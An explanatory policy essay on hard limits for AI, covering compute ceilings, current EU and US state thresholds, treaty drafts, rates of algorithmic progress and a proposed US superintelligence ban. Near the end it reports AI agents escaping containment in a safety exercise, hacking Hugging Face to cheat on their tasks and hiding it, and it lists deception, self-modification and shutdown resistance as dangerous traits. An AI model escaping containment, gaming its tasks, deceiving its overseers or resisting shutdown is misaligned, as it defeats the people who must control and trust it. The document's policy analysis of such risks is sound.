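# Hard Limits on AI Capabilities: Designing Them, Enforcing Them and Deciding When to Impose Them

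## What a hard limit on AI is and what the law now requires

A hard limit on artificial intelligence is a rule that forbids developing or using AI beyond a stated point, such as an amount of computation, a level of ability or a kind of research. It applies to everyone, however careful they are and however much they disclose. The laws that the European Union and three American states have passed for the most advanced models instead set reporting thresholds, above which a developer must report, test or publish something and may then continue.

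Reporting thresholds and hard limits fail in different ways. If a legislature sets a reporting threshold too low, developers of harmless models have to file unnecessary reports. If it sets a hard limit too low, nobody gets those models, and if it sets the limit too high, the limit doesn't prohibit anything dangerous. Drafting a hard limit therefore requires much better information about where the danger starts, and somebody must be able to correct the limit later. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to impose a limit before there are institutions able to administer it. Some think this would do harm, while others think that waiting would make any limit impossible.

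### Training, chips and FLOP

Training is the process that produces a model. Computers work through huge amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once and that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. One such calculation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it.

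Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The estimate comes from a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 30,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand of them running at full speed would need a little under four months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

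These numbers are less exact than they look. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI uses the developer's figure where there is one and otherwise estimates it, for instance from the hardware and how the developer used it. About half of the notable models in the database still have no figure, including many of the newest leading models. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the arithmetic. A database can settle such counting rules by convention, but a statute that sets a threshold in FLOP has to define them in law.

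### What a limit can forbid

A compute ceiling, the usual choice in draft treaties, forbids training any one model with more than a set amount of compute. A capability limit forbids systems that can do certain things, regardless of how much compute their training used. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress, is an example. A research moratorium forbids a line of work, such as getting AI systems to design and build their own more capable successors. A data-centre freeze stops construction of the facilities used for AI models and research, but does not restrict the models or research themselves.

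The freeze is also before Congress as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. From the day of enactment, it would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it is used for developing or operating AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also counts any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. The second criterion is much easier to check, since an inspector can apply it by examining the electrical and cooling equipment, without knowing what the computers are doing.

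The bill would limit growth in the total stock of AI computing capacity, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It would not stop a company from training a larger model in the data centres it already has. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

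The moratorium's aims go well beyond safety. It would last until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. These broad aims may help to build a coalition. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders counts more than 100 local communities with their own data-centre moratoria (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). But the freeze could also continue after AI had been shown to be safe, if Congress had not yet passed the law on electricity bills.

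### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

The public demand for a limit dates from March 2023, when more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter, which the U.S. Senate bill quotes in its findings, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

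No leading laboratory paused, and no government intervened. Musk's company xAI later trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI listed for a time as the largest known training run. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and did not propose a specific verifier.

In October 2025 Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement that instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Rather than a fixed term, the statement set two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

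During 2026 the demand moved into legislatures. S. 4214 was introduced in March, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September lawmakers in both the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI. The heads of two leading laboratories also offered conditional support for slowing down. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The sincerity of these offers can be tested only if someone can find out whether the others have slowed down.

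### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute thresholds. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The Commission can also put a model in that class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

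California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, follows California's law. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026.

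| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
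| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

None of these thresholds is a hard limit. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI exceeded the state threshold by a factor of about nine and the European one by a factor of about 94, and doing so is not an offence under either law. The AI Act does ban some practices, but those bans cover particular uses of AI, regardless of the model's size.

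New York came closest to a hard limit. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, did not let a large developer deploy any frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not restrict training. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend the act, and that the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition.

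The remaining rule in New York and Illinois amounts to a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but need not describe the model. These developers take in more than $500 million a year, and the civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

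A state could end up enforcing a real limit if a large developer wrote one into its own published safety framework. Under all three acts, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its framework, including a commitment such as "we will not train beyond this point." But the developer could rewrite the framework at any time, provided that it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

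The state threshold may already miss important models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, relays Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 and could be true even if the largest ones used more. On either reading, some models that advanced the frontier probably fall outside the states' definition of a frontier model. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it would be more likely to cover them.

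Europe also has the strongest powers. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk, to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, though *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice". A recall order can take one particular model off the European market, but it does not forbid anyone to train another.

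### What it takes to run a limit

A hard limit needs an institution with the legal authority, staff and technical means to forbid, measure, inspect, decide disputes and lift the limit. Parts of such an institution exist, spread across several jurisdictions.

The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but US state acts give almost no authority to stop a frontier model. The Commission's powers all concern the supply of a model, so it would be hard to say whether they cover a company that trained a dangerous system and used it only in-house. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and ask for more reporting, but the act does not let it block a model.

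Regulators rely largely on what developers report. Developers count their own compute, and European law requires them to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must review the state's legal definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify them. The problem looks solvable where there is some trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. It describes a scheme in which cloud companies would check that a developer had notified its government before renting the developer large amounts of capacity. The Board is much less sure about verification between rival states. Expert estimates for verification built into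 chips range from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars.

The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state has done so; New York had an audit rule but dropped it in the March amendments. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its framework and publishes what it is required to, but they will not count its chips. S. 4214 would come closer to chip counting because it would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, although it sets no fine.

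Existing law is strongest on adjudication. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the American states, the attorney general has to sue for the main penalties. These procedures suit disputes about past conduct, but a hard limit would also produce disputes about future conduct, such as whether a training run that starts next month will exceed the limit. A company with a hundred thousand idle chips will not want to wait a year for a ruling.

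No hard limit is in force, so nobody has the job of lifting one. The closest existing power is the Commission's ability to change its own threshold. S. 4214 would leave the decision to Congress. Its freeze has no end date and would end only when a later law met the bill's conditions and expressly terminated it. A deadlocked Congress would therefore prolong the moratorium by doing nothing, and whether that seems a safeguard or a trap depends on one's view of the moratorium. The 2025 statement on superintelligence asks for scientific consensus and public support before a limit is lifted, but does not say who would determine whether either exists.

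## Setting a ceiling on training compute

Treaty drafters who want a hard limit usually define it in training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two thresholds. Above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, states would ban AI systems outright, including their possession and use, for both civilian and military purposes. Between the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers could proceed if they showed that they were following rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The ban on use would have covered models already on sale, including GPT-4. Miotti expected both thresholds to fall as methods improved, and provided for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper one.

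Compute appeals to drafters because frontier training requires it and because governments can find and withhold the chips that supply it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Those chips fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity, whereas algorithms and finished models take up very little space. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive.

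Compute is also countable, and a developer can estimate the total before a training run starts, so an inspector can apply a ceiling before then too. For a ban, this may be compute's most important property. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, would rather limit what AI systems can do. But its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know a system's abilities until after training, "and by then it might be too late".

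### The 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues kept Miotti's figure of 10^24 FLOP for the ban and added a much fuller set of rules. Their agreement would start with the United States and China, then expand to include as many other states as possible.

| Activity | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval; monitoring |
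| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so the last rule applies to any make of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

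In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, and either could refuse approval. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. *Article IV*, an earlier version of the text, treated 30 days of silence from the regulator as approval, although the regulator could extend the period. The later version is more cautious, but it lets one government block the other's research indefinitely. The technical body could also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

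The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so no government could recall them. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models and modify them slightly. For GPT-6 Astra, the allowance is about 0.01% of the original training compute.

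The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the ceiling, though neither was the best model of its year. GPT-6 Astra exceeds the ceiling by a factor of about 940. MIRI estimates that a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but does not claim to know that danger begins there. Developers have "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's error on test text falls as training compute grows. But nobody has a reliable way to convert that error into real-world abilities, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the ceiling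 below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, which it considered not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The figure also allows for one or two more years of progress before an agreement takes effect. MIRI describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods that exist by then.

This argument supports a margin of safety but not a particular size, since it would justify a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP about equally well. MIRI accepts that a ceiling set too low would forgo a great deal of value, but it doesn't estimate that loss so it can be weighed against the risk. A reader of MIRI's post had the opposite worry, that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. That reader thought no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low.

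### What sixteen chips can do

The chip rule and the FLOP lines have to fit together, because anyone could run a cluster of up to 16 H100s without inspection. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training makes use of half that capacity, which is optimistic but realistic, the cluster does

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate, an uninspected cluster would cross the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is longer than most owners would be willing to wait.

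Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. Storing each number in fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second in 8 bits as in 16. Anyone writing a rule that counts FLOP therefore has to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as one operation or half of one.

Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Miotti defined FLOP as 32-bit operations and gave no conversion rule. Developers now do most training in 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reading of this definition would exclude much of a modern training run. Converting by the number of bits would fix this, but it would also raise the ceiling to 4 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic,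 about what DeepSeek-R1 used.

Number formats also affect the chip rule. One of Scher and colleagues' measures of an H100-equivalent multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Newer chips can run 4-bit operations at up to four times their 16-bit speed, but this doesn't raise their score on that measure. If developers learn to train well in 4 bits, a permitted cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year instead of four.

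### How fast a fixed ceiling erodes

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given ability, through better methods and, on most definitions, better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a model trained at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP today. It can match one trained with 10^26 FLOP today after log 100 ÷ log *r* years, which is 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. At those rates, matching GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 6.2 and 1.7 years respectively.

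Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given performance. The low end goes back to Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under threefold a year. Their data cover pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and stop before developers began to put large amounts of compute into later phases.

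The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later phases that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope is 16× a year, while an average using the author's subjective weights is 60×. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

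One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considered the result an overestimate for several reasons. But three levels of ability that did not include some contested models still gave slopes of about 17× to 26× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, got anything from 2× to 400× with a median of around 10×, and called the method "quite unreliable". Each line runs through only a handful of models, and the training compute for many of those is itself an estimate.

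Other estimates fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6×. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10× for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Anson Ho, who wrote it, also worked on the 2024 estimate. He reports a criticism that the statistical model behind one of his papers could have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine.

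The newest figure, about 2.5× a year, is among the lowest. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which pools four estimates and gives half the weight to the falling cost of inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts that fall at around 3× a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This weighting suits Tadepalli's question, how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, better than it suits a ceiling on training.

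| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years until 10^24 buys what 10^26 buys today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60× | none given | 1.1 |

All these rates come from a period when developers were free to train ever larger models. Progress under a ceiling could be much slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15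 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If runs stop growing, gains of this kind stop growing too. Tadepalli estimates that the study's other improvements, which do not depend on scale, come to only about 9% a year. At that rate, it would take about 50 years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP to match what a run of 10^26 achieves today.

Basing a treaty on the 50-year figure would be unwise, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. They also left out gains from better data and post-training, which probably explain much of the recent progress. Cheap compute may have shaped the direction of past research, too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up, and that under a lasting constraint they might learn to make better use of small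 runs, as academic laboratories already do.

A ceiling on training compute would slow development even as efficiency gains erode it. Training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, which together are equivalent to fifteen times as much compute each year. If training compute were fixed, only the efficiency gain would remain, and a year's progress at the present rate would take about two and a half years. If efficiency is instead improving sixtyfold a year, a year's progress at the present rate would take about 17 months, so the ceiling would slow development much less.

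### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that fixed compute thresholds were shortsighted and would likely fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Later developments have supported much of her argument, though some undermine a ceiling more than others.

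Post-training is the easier case because it uses chips that an inspector can count, and Scher and colleagues include it in their definition of a training run. But a regulator who looked only at total training compute would have missed the improvement it brought. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the company focused on post-training a smaller model. On some benchmarks, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, brought as large a gain as the transformer had.

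Fine-tuning an existing model is harder to detect because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is also harder to detect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. On a literal reading, this excludes the compute that an older, larger model uses to generate training data. A developer could therefore use a model from before the agreement to train a new one while staying below 10^24 FLOP.

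Inference scaling is the most serious difficulty. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best, and none of this adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, extra inference could immediately reduce the training compute needed by as much as several years of algorithmic progress would.

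This route has practical limits. A model is trained once, but every task needs the extra inference. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference take a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. By the calculation above, an uninspected cluster of 16 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which is enough to run some capable models, but not in large numbers.

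A compute ceiling can be too loose or too strict for narrow models. A model that designs proteins or predicts the behaviour of viruses may be dangerous at a small fraction of the ceiling, while a very large model for driving cars may pose no danger of the relevant kind. The exceptions in the 2025 draft would help the harmless large models, but its FLOP thresholds would not catch a dangerous model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP.

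The standard reply is that compute was only meant as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and other tests then determine what should happen to them. Ansari also regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen that cannot govern AI alone. This is a good defence of a reporting threshold but a weaker one of a ceiling, because a model that exceeds a ceiling is normally ruled out without a second test.

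A better argument for a ceiling is that no other measure is available before training begins. This argument is strongest for systems more capable than any that exist, because they would probably come from very large runs and developers would have no comparable model to distil or fine-tune. It is weak for abilities that existing models have, because developers keep finding ways to reproduce them with less compute. So a legislator who mainly fears superintelligence has more reason to choose a compute ceiling than one who wants to stop today's hacking or biological abilities from spreading.

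### What a drafter can change

The obvious remedy for erosion is to lower the ceiling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP has to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and it reaches the monitoring threshold of 10^22 after 4.2 years. The limit on uninspected clusters has to shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and fewer than one after about two and a half. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, the limit drops below one H100 in about eight months. Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would be hard to find. Lowering the limits would therefore work for a few years at most, which is the main reason they also propose restricting research into better algorithms.

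A ceiling's effect depends partly on who must act to change it. In the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. If they disagree, the old threshold returns, even though training methods keep improving. A schedule in the treaty itself would instead lower the ceiling every year unless the parties agreed to hold it. But the schedule would need a rate, and estimates range from 2.5× to 60×. If the ceiling fell too quickly, it would soon ban harmless models.

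*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would instead tie revisions to evidence. A panel of experts would lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. The panel could get its data under the 2025 draft, which requires developers in its middle band to hand over copies of their models on request. But the panel would not learn about methods that developers kept secret, and tests of ability are imprecise, so Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin.

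A drafter can also count the compute used in every later round of a model's training and the compute older models used to produce its training data. Inference is harder to include because it happens in billions of small requests and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. A national law could therefore cover inference at commercial providers fairly soon, but a treaty between rivals could not yet depend on these methods.

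The remaining option is to add a second test to the one for total training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general one. A ceiling could similarly be lower for chosen fields. Scher and colleagues instead rely on the power to pause a run in the middle band if it shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which their draft does not define.

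## Defining a limit by what an AI system can do

A capability limit forbids the dangerous ability itself, so better training methods don't weaken it, and it can cover a small dangerous model without banning a large harmless one. But it is harder to write and enforce than a compute ceiling, which mostly requires counting operations. The law has to describe the ability in words that a court can apply and that let a developer work out in advance what is legal, and regulators need a test that shows whether a particular system has the ability.

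### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent attempt in the US Congress is S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system meets the definition if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

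Either condition is enough. Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a narrow model able to design a pathogen could therefore qualify without being generally intelligent. The model's developer would have a reasonable defence, since designing a pathogen falls well short of planning and carrying out an attack with one.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first used a broader definition. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which preceded the bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill as introduced covers only systems that outperform humans in most domains. A model as good as a competent professional at law, programming and mathematics would have met the summary's definition, but probably not the bill's.

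Neither wording specifies which humans are the standard. A model might outperform the average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than a specialist at every one of them, so its legality could depend on which group is used. There is also no obvious way to count domains. If medicine counts as one domain and each branch of mathematics as another, "most domains" means something quite different from what it would mean if the domains were the occupations in a labour survey.

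An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has a narrower definition. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it to set up a Department of Energy programme for evaluating advanced AI. It counts a system as superintelligent only if the system can operate autonomously for long periods, performs at or above the human level in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A highly capable system that could not modify itself would fall outside Hawley's definition but within that of Sanders and Casar. Perrigo reported in September on a bill with the same aim in Britain, where legislators also have to choose which human standard to use, which domains to cover and whether meeting one condition is enough.

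The American ban would also apply well before superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Five appear in press accounts of the bill:

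- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Reason gives the first two, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the other three. The sixth may be resistance to being switched off, since Bernie Sanders's Senate office promised in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

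Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani describes as dissolution by a court. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a developer could commit the offence without meaning to build anything forbidden. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. For the pause, it sets the limit by compute, at 10^25 operations, rather than by capability.

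### Whether the Act would outlaw today's models

Reason argues that the Act would make companies criminals for models they already run, while Ganglani says that no current model meets the definition of superintelligence. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Reason is discussing the precursor clause rather than that definition.

Ganglani bases his claim on benchmark results he collects himself and on his observation that the best language models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. But a system can fail some of an intern's tasks and still beat people at most tasks. His conclusion is most likely to hold if the standard is the leading human expert in each field, but it is already doubtful if the standard is an average adult and the tasks are done at a keyboard.

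Reason's case is stronger, and much of the evidence for it comes from the bill's sponsors. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

Recent incidents leave little doubt that AI systems can hack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, which is evidence that AI systems can deceive humans.

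That trait would be easy to prove in much weaker systems too. Any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email or bluff in a game of poker has some capacity to deceive. Self-modification would be similarly easy to prove. Ganglani considers software that automatically searches for better training settings to be a weak form of self-improvement. A good chemistry textbook gives a person who knows no chemistry some help towards making a weapon.

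The research trait is more debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A court might not consider a doubling "great". Reason replies that the prohibition also covers a capacity to "automate" research, without qualifying that word. A developer could answer that automating the process means automating all of it, including the choice of what to study, and that people still do part of that work.

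On a literal reading, Reason is right about the precursor clause, which would cover the leading models of 2026 and probably many older ones. Because the ban extends to possession, it might also cover a student who had downloaded an open model to a laptop, if the student knew enough about the risk to count as reckless.

The sponsors could reply that they do want to act against current models, which they say companies can't properly control. Under their summary, the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a developer might be able to repair a model and keep it. But Roll Call also reports that Casar gave an assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. To honour that assurance, the drafters would have to say how much of each ability is too much. They would also do well to drop or tighten "could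 lead to", because a larger memory or a cleaner set of training data could also lead to superintelligence, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids.

### Red lines and company thresholds

Some prohibitions avoid the problem of measuring ability by forbidding a use. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Some of its organisers' examples forbid people to do certain things with AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what systems themselves can do, such as copying themselves without human approval or resisting shutdown.

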